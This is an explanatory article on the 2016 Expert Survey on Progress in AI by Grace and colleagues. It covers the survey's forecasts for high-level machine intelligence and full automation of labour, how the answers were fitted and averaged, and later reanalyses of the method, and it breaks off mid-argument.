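# The 2016 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues: its forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour

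## What the 2016 survey asked, and who answered

In the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), 352 machine learning researchers estimated when machines would outperform people at single tasks, at whole occupations and at everything. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was defined as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061). Full automation of labour (FAOL) was defined as the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents expected FAOL much later, with a 10% chance within 20 years (by 2036) and a 50% chance within 122 years (by 2138). Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) published these figures in *When Will AI Exceed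 Human Performance?*, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and rounded the 122 years to 120 in their abstract.

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They wanted the results to inform policy. They argued that self-driving technology alone might replace millions of driving jobs, and that governments hoping to prepare for such changes need some idea of when to expect them. Evidence on timing can come from trends in computing hardware and machine performance, and also from the expectations of the people who build AI systems.

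### Earlier surveys and a stricter definition

Polls like this go back to 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Their median answer was 50 years. Several more surveys followed between 2009 and 2013. The largest was by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who wrote to 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies. Their paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...", and Grace's team started from this definition. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a running list of these polls by AI Impacts, puts the dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI between 2035 and 2050 for surveys from this period.

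| Survey | Respondents | What they forecast | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 | A machine that passes the Turing test | 2040 |
| Winter Intelligence conference, 2011 | 35 | "Human-level machine intelligence" | 2050 |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011–12 | 37 | AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2035 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | A machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |

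Many of these respondents worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build machines with broad human-like ability directly instead of solving one narrow problem at a time. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) point out in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that AGI groups supplied over 40% of the replies to Müller and Bostrom's survey. These groups also gave the earliest dates. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among attendees of the AGI conferences, 2048 among attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect AGI researchers to be optimistic: hopeful people are more likely to join such a project, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers also work on the problem closest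 to the survey's question.

Grace's team surveyed a different population from Müller and Bostrom and changed the definition. The new definition covered every task instead of "most professions", required machines to do better than human workers instead of matching a typical human, and added a condition on cost. Grace (2017) explained in *Some survey results!* that the team feared respondents had read the older definition as a fairly low bar. Müller and Bostrom also had doubts about it, and wrote that they might have done better to say whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

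All else equal, the 2016 survey's harder target should get later forecasts, and it did. The closest match to the older surveys is the plain median among 2016 respondents who answered a question in Müller and Bostrom's style, which Grace gives as 2057. (The 2061 figure is a slightly different quantity because it comes from averaging whole probability curves.) The 2057 median is 17 years later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040, but nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the definition and how much to having fewer AGI enthusiasts among the respondents. The difference is therefore weak evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic between 2013 and 2016.

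### What the two questions said

The paper's main text gives only the core of each definition, but AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that respondents saw more. The HLMI page defined the term as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Its instructions were to disregard any part of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

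Under the second instruction, surgery would count as automatable if a machine could perform it better and more cheaply than surgeons, even if patients refused it or the law forbade it. So neither headline number is a forecast of when people will lose their jobs, though the abstract's phrase "automating all human jobs in 120 years" is easy to read as one.

The HLMI question then asked for a forecast, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents who got the labour question first read that an occupation becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, with the same two instructions attached. They forecast when this would happen for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Next they named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become fully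 automatable, and made a forecast for it too. Finally, they forecast FAOL, the point when "all occupations are fully automatable". The labour questions did not include the assumption about scientific activity.

Respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) decades before full automation of labour. These forecasts conflict if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, because machines that can do every task can then do every occupation. The survey gave each person a random selection of questions, so the conflict could arise without any respondent noticing it. Most got the HLMI question, and a smaller group got the labour question. The paper's breakdown of HLMI forecasts by citation count covers 224 people.

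The questionnaire had a third, indirect approach, borrowed from the economist Robin Hanson. It asked people how long they had worked in their subfield and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the subfield had covered in that time. One can extrapolate a date from those answers, but neither headline figure uses them.

### Two ways to ask for a probability

The survey asked for probabilities because a single date would hide how unsure a respondent was. Each answer describes part of a cumulative distribution function (CDF), a curve that gives, for each future year, the probability that the event has happened by then. In symbols, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the unknown arrival time. The curve never falls, since anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Drawing the whole curve would take too long in a 12-minute survey, so each respondent gave three points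 on it.

The survey asked for forecasts in two ways. Half the respondents got the fixed-probabilities wording, which asked how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got the fixed-years wording, which asked how likely the event was within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

Both versions sample the same curve of probability over time. A respondent who answers 10, 40 and 100 years to the first version should answer the second with a 10% chance within 10 years, a 50% chance within 40, and something in between for 20. In practice, the fixed-years version produced later forecasts. Earlier HLMI surveys had used fixed probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting tend to use fixed years. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which is more accurate, so they used both and averaged the results.

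The fixed-years version of the HLMI question asked about 10, 20 and 40 years, while the labour questions asked about 10, 20 and 50. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the team's own results page, calls the 40 a typo. The paper's appendix lists 10, 25 and 50 years, which matches neither version in the printout. The effect on the HLMI forecast is modest, because 40 years is close to the 45-year result. The labour forecast has a bigger problem of this kind, though not because of a typo. Respondents with the fixed-years wording gave no probabilities for dates more than 50 years away, so for that half of the group the curve around year 122 is entirely extrapolated.

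### The sample

The survey population was everyone who had published in 2015 at either of two leading machine learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then known as NIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The team emailed 1,634 authors, and 352 of them (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. About four in five respondents worked in academia.

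This was a better way to find experts than most earlier surveys had used, because researchers were invited for publishing at a selective conference rather than for their interest in the far future of AI. The team also tried to keep that interest from affecting who replied. They kept the survey short and confidential, left its content and goals out of the invitation, and offered money ($250 to every tenth person who finished, according to the closing page). People learned the topic only when they opened the survey. Its first page described a study of progress in artificial intelligence but did not mention machines that outperform humans at everything.

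Still, almost four in five of the invited researchers did not answer. To see whether they differed from those who did, the team looked up public information, such as academic websites and Google Scholar profiles, on respondents and on a random sample of 399 non-respondents. (This check counts 406 respondents, not 352, and the paper does not explain the extra 54.)

| | Respondents | Non-respondents | p-value |
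|---|---|---|---|
| Mean citations | 2,741 | 4,528 | 0.011 |
| Mean years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 | 0.00006 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% | 0.020 |
| Undergraduate study in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 0.28 |
| Undergraduate study in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 0.31 |

Grace and colleagues describe the differences between respondents and non-respondents as small and call the sample representative. That is fair for region but hard to accept for citations and experience. On average, respondents had about 40% fewer citations and two and a half fewer years of experience than non-respondents, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

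These differences would bias the forecasts only if seniority or citation count also went with earlier or later dates, and in the paper's regression neither did so to a statistically significant degree. The published test statistics imply that the two groups differed by about 0.3 standard deviations in seniority, and the regression associates one standard deviation of seniority with HLMI dates about 10% further away. Together, these figures imply a shift of roughly 3%, or a little over a year on a 45-year forecast. The difference in citations would shift the forecast by about as much in the opposite direction. These estimates are imprecise, but even at the upper end of the regression's margin of error, the shift from seniority would be around 10%. Region did predict the forecasts strongly, but the two groups had a roughly similar regional mix.

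The 2016 team's check compares careers, so it doesn't directly measure what the 79% who didn't respond expected. Researchers who found the subject silly may have closed the page, or those fascinated by it may have been keener to finish. Müller and Bostrom encountered the first kind of researcher in their own survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They then pressed 28 non-respondents for forecasts by personal email and got three more replies, two earlier than their group's median and one later, which is too few to show whether non-respondents' views differed. The 2016 team did not attempt a similar follow-up.

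Grace discussed the issue at length in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She was mostly defending the 2023 edition, especially its finding that the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad, so her arguments apply only in part to the 2016 dates. Her points about the vague invitation and name recognition do apply. The closing page of the 2016 survey listed Grace and Salvatier under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its concern about AI risk, but she thinks the institute was much less famous then. When she varied the logos on invitations in 2022, she also saw no systematic effect on response rates.

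Her point about dropouts is harder to apply to the 2016 survey. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people could have quit in disgust partway through. But the 2022 survey, which was closer to the 2016 one in size and population, had a figure of only 73%, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The same paper cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, so the 2016 survey's 21% is unremarkable.

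Grace's best evidence against non-response bias is that in 2023, respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else. That evidence is about risk rather than dates, and the closest equivalent from 2016 is a question about how much respondents had thought about when HLMI would arrive. Only 8% answered "a great deal", and a third said little or very little, so enthusiasts cannot have made up most of the sample. Another 31% answered "a lot", though, and no one knows whether that is typical of machine learning researchers. Grace accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying some people far more than the usual $50 to see whether the answers change. Her evidence makes a large bias in the 2016 dates unlikely, but a bias of several years would be very hard to detect.

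Another concern is that NIPS and ICML authors represent machine learning and not AI as a whole. The team could point to Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), which put an almost identical HLMI question to 200 authors from general AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. Their median dates for a 50% chance of HLMI were 2061 and 2065, close to the machine learning researchers' 2057. This is only partly reassuring, because Walsh's respondents answered the HLMI question after sorting 70 occupations by whether machines could take them over. In the 2016 survey, people who thought about particular occupations first gave later dates, so the question order may have affected Walsh's results too.

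## How separate answers became one forecast

To get the HLMI forecast, Grace's team fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%, which was 2061, 45 years after the survey. Respondents didn't see the curves fitted to their answers, and the method could produce this result even if nobody answered "45 years". Other reasonable ways of combining the same answers give similar dates for HLMI, but the FAOL date depends much more on the method.

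### Fitting a curve to each person

Three points leave open what a person believes about all the other years. Grace and colleagues filled the gaps with a gamma distribution, a two-parameter family of curves for positive quantities such as waiting times. The shape parameter k controls how slowly the curve gets going, and the scale parameter θ, measured in years, stretches it along the time axis. The probability that the event has happened within t years is

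F(t; k, θ) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ,

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. When the shape is 2, this simplifies to F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ)e^(−t/θ), which anyone can check on a calculator.

The team chose k and θ for each person by least squares. If the person's three answers are the pairs (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), the best curve is the one that minimises

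(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

The same formula works for both wordings because it only compares the probability in each answer with the height of the curve at the year in that answer.

Two invented respondents show how this works. Respondent A gives the median HLMI answers that AI Impacts lists for the fixed-probabilities wording, and respondent B gives the median answers for the fixed-years wording.

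| | Year | Answer | Gamma curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (shape 2, scale 23.8 years) | 15 | 10% | 13% |
| | 40 | 50% | 50% |
| | 100 | 90% | 92% |
| B (shape 2, scale 36.5 years) | 10 | 1% | 3% |
| | 20 | 10% | 10.5% |
| | 40 | 30% | 30% |

These illustrative curves use a shape of 2 to keep the arithmetic simple. A least-squares search would find slightly better fits for both people. B's curve reaches 50% near year 61, but B gave no answer for any date after year 40, so that date comes from the shape of the gamma curve.

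For HLMI this extrapolation is fairly short. For FAOL it is very long, because the median answers under the fixed-years wording were 0%, 0.01% and 3% for 10, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with a shape of 8 and a scale of 14 years matches all three almost exactly and reaches 50% in about year 107. A curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of 187 years is within about half a percentage point of each answer, but reaches 50% in about year 314. A least-squares fit would give the first curve, only because of tiny differences between probabilities near zero. Few people can tell a 0.01% chance from a 0.5% chance by introspection, so the fitted date means very little for a respondent who gave these answers.

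### Averaging the curves

The aggregate forecast is the mean of everyone's fitted probabilities at each year:

F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.

The averaged curve, F̄(t), is a mixture distribution. It is the distribution you get if you pick a respondent at random and then draw an arrival date from that person's curve. The team averaged over the two question wordings in the same way. The headline date is the value of t at which F̄(t) = 50%.

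At year 40, A's curve is at 50% and B's is at 30%, so the mean is 40%. At year 49, the curves are at 61% and 39%, and the mean reaches 50%. The joint forecast of A and B is therefore 49 years, close to the survey's 45 years.

The match is worse at the low end. The average of A and B reaches 10% at about year 15, but the survey's aggregate forecast reaches it at year 9. The real sample must have included people with much earlier dates than A or B, and a few such people can greatly raise the mean in the early years. If one respondent in ten were certain of HLMI by 2025 and everyone else thought it impossible by then, the mean for 2025 would be 10%. So the reported "10% chance within 9 years" does not mean that a typical respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025. Among respondents asked for a probability at 10 years, the median answer was 1%.

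A large group of late forecasters has the opposite effect, delaying the 50% date. Suppose 40% of respondents stay near zero for the whole period. The other 60% must then average 83% before the overall mean reaches 50%, because 0.6 × 83% ≈ 50%. If they all had A's curve, they would reach 50% in year 40 but 83% only in year 77, so the aggregate forecast would be 77 years. If more than half of respondents stayed near zero, the mean would never reach 50%.

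Some respondents think the event will never happen. In the 2023 edition of the survey, which used the same method, Grace and colleagues replaced answers such as "never" and "infinity" with 100 million years, and found that the exact number made no difference. That makes sense, since a respondent with such a late date adds almost nothing to the mean in any year of interest. But every gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%, so the method can't represent a belief that HLMI has, say, a 30% chance of never arriving.

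In the paper's lists of milestones and occupations, "median" means the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's answer.

### Why the paper also gives 2057

The 2018 paper's main forecast for HLMI is 2061, but when it compares its respondents with those in Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, it uses 2057, which Grace identifies as the plain median under the fixed-probabilities wording. (That median was 40 years, which would give 2056 if counted from 2016. The extra year may come from counting from 2017, when the paper first appeared.)

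A plain median was the right figure to compare with Walsh's, because his were medians too. His AI experts' median was 2061, which matches the 2016 survey's aggregate forecast only by coincidence, since the two are different statistics. The comparison is still looser than the paper suggests. The paper calls Walsh's question "almost identical", but he used Müller and Bostrom's older, less demanding definition. His respondents also chose from a list of dates that jumped from 2050 to 2075, and he interpolated to get a median between them. The 2057 figure also leaves out everyone who got the fixed-years wording, which produced later forecasts.

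Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) got a third date from the same data in *Forecasting AI Progress*, where they reanalysed the 2016 answers to compare them with a new survey. They fitted the same gamma curves, but instead of averaging the curves, they took the median of the shape parameters and, separately, the median of the scale parameters. The single curve they drew from those two numbers reaches 50% in 2058.

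| Method applied to the 2016 HLMI answers | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Plain median answer, fixed-probabilities wording only | 2057 |
| One gamma curve from the median shape and median scale | 2058 |
| Mean of all fitted curves (the headline figure) | 2061 |

Zhang and colleagues preferred their method because it is simpler and less sensitive to outliers, and they cited evidence that it gives more accurate forecasts. It also produces a steeper curve than the mean does, which implies more confidence about the date. They attributed part of the steepness to the gamma curve's assumption that HLMI will eventually arrive.

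The HLMI date is therefore fairly stable, with only four years between the earliest and latest of these figures. The FAOL forecast varies more. The averaged curves gave 122 years, while the plain median under the fixed-probabilities wording was 90 years on AI Impacts' results page and 100 in a table in the paper.

### What the confidence interval measures

The paper's graph of the HLMI forecast shows a shaded band around the average curve, labelled a 95% confidence interval. The team produced it by bootstrapping, a way of estimating how much a result depends on who happened to be in the sample. They drew respondents at random from the real sample, with replacement, so some people appeared several times and others not at all. Each person's answers were kept together. They then recalculated the average curve, and repeated the whole process 10,000 times. The band contains the middle 95% of the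 resulting probabilities at each year.

The band around the average curve shows how precisely the survey estimated the average opinion of people like its respondents. Its width depends largely on sample size. A table in the 2023 paper lists 259 responses for HLMI and 97 for FAOL in 2016, before cleaning. Because every probability lies between 0 and 100%, the band at the 50% point can't extend much more than 6 percentage points either side for HLMI and 10 for FAOL. The average HLMI curve rises by about one point a year between its 10% and 50% dates, so 6 points correspond to roughly five or six years. The FAOL curve takes 102 years to rise from 10% to 50%, so 10 points correspond to about 25 years.

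The band does not show how much individual respondents disagreed. An interval covering 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the whole graph, as Tom Adamczewski found when he plotted one for the 2023 survey. The band also leaves out any error that resampling the same people can't reveal, such as a difference between respondents and non-respondents or the wrong choice of curve. It certainly does not give a range of dates within which HLMI is 95% likely to arrive. When the band became narrower in 2023, Grace and colleagues warned readers that this was because the sample was larger, not because respondents agreed more closely.

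### Testing the method on the 2023 data

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, AI Impacts, December 2024) is the most thorough check of these calculations. It uses answers from the 2023 survey rather than the 2016 one. The method was the same in both years, so the paper's findings about the method should largely apply to the 2016 survey, but its dates do not.

Adamczewski began with the gamma fit. A curve with two parameters can pass through any two points of a valid forecast but generally not three, so the fit often changes people's answers. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which cut the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to one in 5,000. He estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

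He blamed the least-squares formula for the worst cases. It treats a miss of 5 percentage points as equally bad at 50% and at 99%, though near 99% such a miss is a much bigger change in belief. As a result, the search sometimes matched two answers perfectly and ignored the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer and never the 50% one. He recommends a different measure of error, the log loss, which for a stated probability p and a fitted probability q is

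−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

This penalises a curve heavily for being nearly certain when the respondent was not.

Switching to log loss or replacing the gamma with another standard family, such as the Weibull, barely changed the aggregate forecast. Adamczewski also tried "flexible" curves of his own design, which pass exactly through all three points, and these made little difference either. That result is more convincing because he might have been expected to find that his own curves mattered.

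He does not fully understand why the effect is so small, but notes that most of the fits were acceptable. Averaging probably helps too. Moving one person from 90% to 99.98% is a huge change in odds but only 10 percentage points in probability, which almost disappears in a mean of hundreds of people. Bad fits are a bigger problem when studying individuals. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which reports a later survey of AI researchers and the public, dropped the planned gamma distribution and tried a series of more flexible families instead.

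### Mean, median or odds

How the curves were combined mattered much more than which curves were fitted. There is no standard way to combine forecasts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of three equally trusted weather models that put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%, and says that the correct method depends on the setting. The mean of those forecasts is 35% and the median is 25%.

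A third option is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and converts that back into a probability. For the hurricane this gives 31%. Its main attraction is that it gives weight to extreme forecasts. In Adamczewski's example, one expert says 10% and another says 1%. If the second expert changes to 0.1%, the ordinary mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

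He could not use it on the survey, because many fitted curves are so close to 0 or 100% that a single person can push the combined result to one extreme. Capping the extreme values avoids this, but then the choice of cap largely determines the answer. Averaging people's dates instead of their probabilities is worse still. For a 50% chance of FAOL, the mean answer in 2023 was about 784,000 years, compared with a median of 70, because some people had said "never" or something like it.

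That left the mean and the median of the probabilities at each year. For every question he examined, the median started below the mean and later rose above it. The median curve is steeper because the few people who expect the event very soon or very late have little effect on it. The contrast was greatest for FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, respondents clustered near zero and near 100%. When answers split like this, the mean is a middling probability that few people hold, and the median can move from one cluster to the other over a short period.

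Adamczewski chose the median and pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he considered the two questions nearly the same. His table compares the result with the older method's.

| 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

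(The 2023 paper gives 2116 for the 50% date of FAOL, slightly later than the figure in this table.)

The 50% date moved from 2047 to 2073 mostly because he pooled the answers to the two questions. When he kept the questions apart, his method gave almost the same 50% dates as the old one. Using the median instead of the mean changes the ends of the forecast. Although the pooled forecast includes all the late FAOL answers, it reaches 80% seven years before the mean forecast for HLMI alone.

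Individual views varied far more than the pooled curve suggests. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%, and for 2103 from 25% to 100%. Adamczewski had "very high" confidence that showing this range was an improvement, but only "very low" confidence in using the median. He chose it only because it gives the same answer whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the dates. There is a good case for planning around the mean, since disagreement among experts is a reason to be less sure, and the mean reflects that disagreement. The median better describes what a typical researcher thinks.

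He argues for pooling because of how people use the results. Among the first 20 papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, he found seven that gave a date for either question. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the much later FAOL date. Seven papers is a small sample, but it supports his worry that separate results let readers pick the one they prefer. But a pooled figure hides the survey's strangest finding, that two similar questions got answers about 70 years apart. He was only moderately confident about pooling, and he advises against quoting any single year. His shortest suggested summary is that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

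## How far the answers differed by person, region and wording

The averaged HLMI curve from the 2016 survey takes 36 years to rise from a 10% chance to a 50% chance. It rises this slowly because individual researchers were very unsure, they disagreed with one another, and the wording of the questions affected their answers.

For an averaged curve, the split between uncertainty and disagreement has an exact form. If respondent i's curve has a mean arrival time μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², then

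variance of the aggregate forecast = (mean of the σᵢ²) + (variance of the μᵢ).

Each σᵢ² measures how unsure one person was, and the spread of the μᵢ measures how much people disagreed. Each person saw only one wording, so any effect of wording adds to the spread of the μᵢ and counts as disagreement. The invented respondents A and B give the median HLMI answers under the two wordings. A's curve has a mean of 48 years and a standard deviation of 34, and B's has a mean of 73 and a standard deviation of 52. Their individual uncertainty makes up 92% of the variance in their combined forecast, and the difference between their means makes up only 8%. The real respondents disagreed much more than this, because A and B each represent the middle of their group.

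### Disagreement between researchers

The 2018 paper's main graph shows a random selection of individual HLMI curves in grey behind the average. The blogger Scott Alexander, who disclosed that he was dating Grace, wrote on Slate Star Codex Abridged (2017) that several researchers were practically certain of HLMI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. Some of that certainty may come from gamma curves that fit the researchers' answers poorly, but poor fits can't account for a range this wide. In the interview *How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Wiblin asked Grace whether the people with the steepest curves had misunderstood the question. She guessed that they had not, and that part of the field was very optimistic.

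In the 2023 survey, the middle 70% of raw answers about the chance of HLMI within 40 years ranged from 10% to 95%, according to Adamczewski.

Respondents seem not to have known how much their forecasts differed. The 2016 survey asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and AI Impacts reports that more than half chose "not much", the lowest of three options. This surprised Grace, though she had not checked whether the people who thought they were near the middle really were. Respondents' uncertainty about their own forecasts may help explain the answer. Under the fixed-probabilities wording, the median respondent put 85 years between the date when HLMI would have a 10% chance of existing and the date when it would have a 90% chance. Someone that unsure could reasonably think that a colleague whose 50% date was 20 years later held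 much the same view.

### Where respondents took their first degree

Of the characteristics Grace and colleagues examined, only region was associated with a large difference in forecast HLMI dates. The aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 30 years for the 68 respondents who took their first degree in Asia and in 74 years for the 64 who took it in North America. (Another 58 had studied in Europe and 21 elsewhere.) The two largest national groups were slightly further apart, at 28 years for the 36 respondents from China and 76 years for the 53 from the United States.

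The labour questions also produced regional differences, but of very uneven size.

| Years until a 50% chance of full automation | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

The paper gives no group sizes for these figures. If the 97 people who answered the FAOL question were split between regions in the same way as the HLMI respondents, each column is based on about 30 people's answers. The Asian group's forecasts also contradict each other, because they put machines being able to do every occupation five years before machines being able to do AI research, which is itself an occupation. Small groups and long extrapolation could produce this even if no individual's answers were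 contradictory, so the last two rows deserve much less trust than the first three.

To check whether other factors explained the HLMI gap, the team regressed the logarithm of each person's 50% date, in years from 2016, on region, gender, citations, seniority and question wording. With Asia as the baseline, the coefficient for North America was 1.05, which multiplies the number of years by e^1.05, or about 2.9. So if a researcher educated in Asia said 30 years, an otherwise similar one educated in North America would be expected to say about 86. The standard error of 0.21 implies a 95% range of 1.9 to 4.3 for this multiplier. For Europe, the multiplier was about 1.7, with a range of 1.1 to 2.6.

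The North American result is very unlikely to be due to chance. Differences in career stage are also a very unlikely explanation, since neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates. Grace and colleagues offer no tested explanation for the gap. They used the place of a person's first degree as a stand-in for country of origin, and many of the Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia by 2016, so it is hard to attribute the whole gap to the labs or companies where people worked.

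A habit of giving smaller numbers can't explain the gap between the Asian and North American forecasts either, because it would also have brought forward the Asian date for truck driving, which is less than half a year from the North American one. Perhaps researchers everywhere had seen the same self-driving prototypes and drawn the same conclusion. But the regions didn't agree on every job thought to be close to automation. Respondents expected retail sales to be automated nearly as soon as truck driving, yet the North American date was twice as far away as the Asian one.

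The headline forecast of 2061 averages all respondents, so it depends partly on how many came from each region. The North Americans alone would have given 2090. The gap between Asia and North America reappeared in both later surveys, so it was not peculiar to the 2016 sample.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The fixed-years wording generally gave later forecasts than the fixed-probabilities wording. For HLMI, people asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance gave a median of 40 years, while people asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%. AI Impacts lists the medians for every question of this type.

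| | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5, 10, 20 | 50%, 75%, 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5, 13.5, 20 | 30%, 60%, 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10, 30, 50 | 5%, 20%, 50% |
| HLMI | 15, 40, 100 | 1%, 10%, 30% (in 40 years) |
| AI researcher | 25, 50, 100 | 0%, 1%, 10% |
| Last occupation, named by the respondent | 50, 100, 200 | 0%, 0%, 3.5% |
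| FAOL | 50, 90, 200 | 0%, 0.01%, 3% |

Wording made more difference for jobs that respondents expected to be automated later. For truck drivers, both groups put an even chance of automation at 10 years and differed only at higher probabilities, with one group expecting a 90% chance within 20 years and the other 75%. The even-chance dates differed by about three years for retail salespeople and by 20 years for surgeons. For AI researchers, the median respondent given one wording expected an even chance in 50 years, while the median respondent given the other put the chance within 50 years at 10%.

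In the regression, respondents given the fixed-years wording put HLMI about 1.4 times as far away as those given the other wording. That estimate would be weak evidence on its own, because its 95% range runs from almost no effect to nearly double. It is more convincing because Grace and colleagues saw the same pattern in most of the task and occupation questions, and in earlier tests on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where members of the public do small paid jobs.

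Nobody knows why the wording had this effect. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Grace speculated that people like to give low probabilities whenever they can. Someone asked for the chance of an event by each of three dates would then give three low numbers, while someone asked when the chance would reach 90% would choose a date that sounds remote, such as 50 years away. This can't be a fixed habit, because respondents readily gave high probabilities when they thought an event was close, as with the automation of truck driving. The explanation fits distant events better, where respondents had little else to go on.

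Averaging the two wordings made the 2016 forecast later than the older surveys' method would have. Those surveys asked for dates at fixed probabilities without first asking about occupations, and that combination produced the earliest dates of the four tried in 2016.

### Asking about tasks or about occupations

A much bigger discrepancy separates HLMI from FAOL. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, FAOL must arrive no later than HLMI, so for any number of years t,

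P(FAOL within t years) ≥ P(HLMI within t years).

Respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much sooner than full automation of labour (FAOL). The median chance they gave of reaching each within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. The median time to a 50% chance was 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for FAOL. Respondents even expected HLMI before the automation of their own job, for which the median was 50 years.

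Alexander noticed that the median forecast for FAOL was some 40 years later than the one for AI research, the hardest of the four listed jobs, and wondered what other job could take so long. Respondents had each named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and the median forecast gave it a 50% chance of being automated within 100 years, about the same as for FAOL. Most respondents seem to have recognised, correctly, that the date for "all occupations" is the date for the hardest one, whereas the HLMI group was not asked to look for the hardest task.

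This makes the preceding questions about jobs a strong candidate for the cause. Grace suggested to Wiblin that people who read "every task" picture things that take five minutes, while those who read "surgeon" picture hours of work that someone has to direct. Alexander similarly suggested that respondents may have put the automation of AI research so late because they knew in detail what it involves, whereas writing a bestseller looked simple from outside. While the team was developing the survey, one AI researcher told them that people took "human level" to mean a person without special skills. He proposed the occupation questions because he expected, correctly, that they would get very different answers.

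Thinking about jobs is probably not enough by itself to add 50 years to a forecast. Toby Walsh's respondents sorted 70 occupations before they forecast HLMI, yet their median dates were only a few years later than the comparable date from the 2016 survey. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that trying to identify the last job to be automated matters more than the mere mention of jobs.

The other explanations are weaker. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so respondents who expected a catastrophe would give later dates for FAOL. A little arithmetic shows how bad the catastrophe would have to be. Someone who held both median views and accepted the logic above would have to satisfy

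0.01% ≥ P(no disruption) × 10%,

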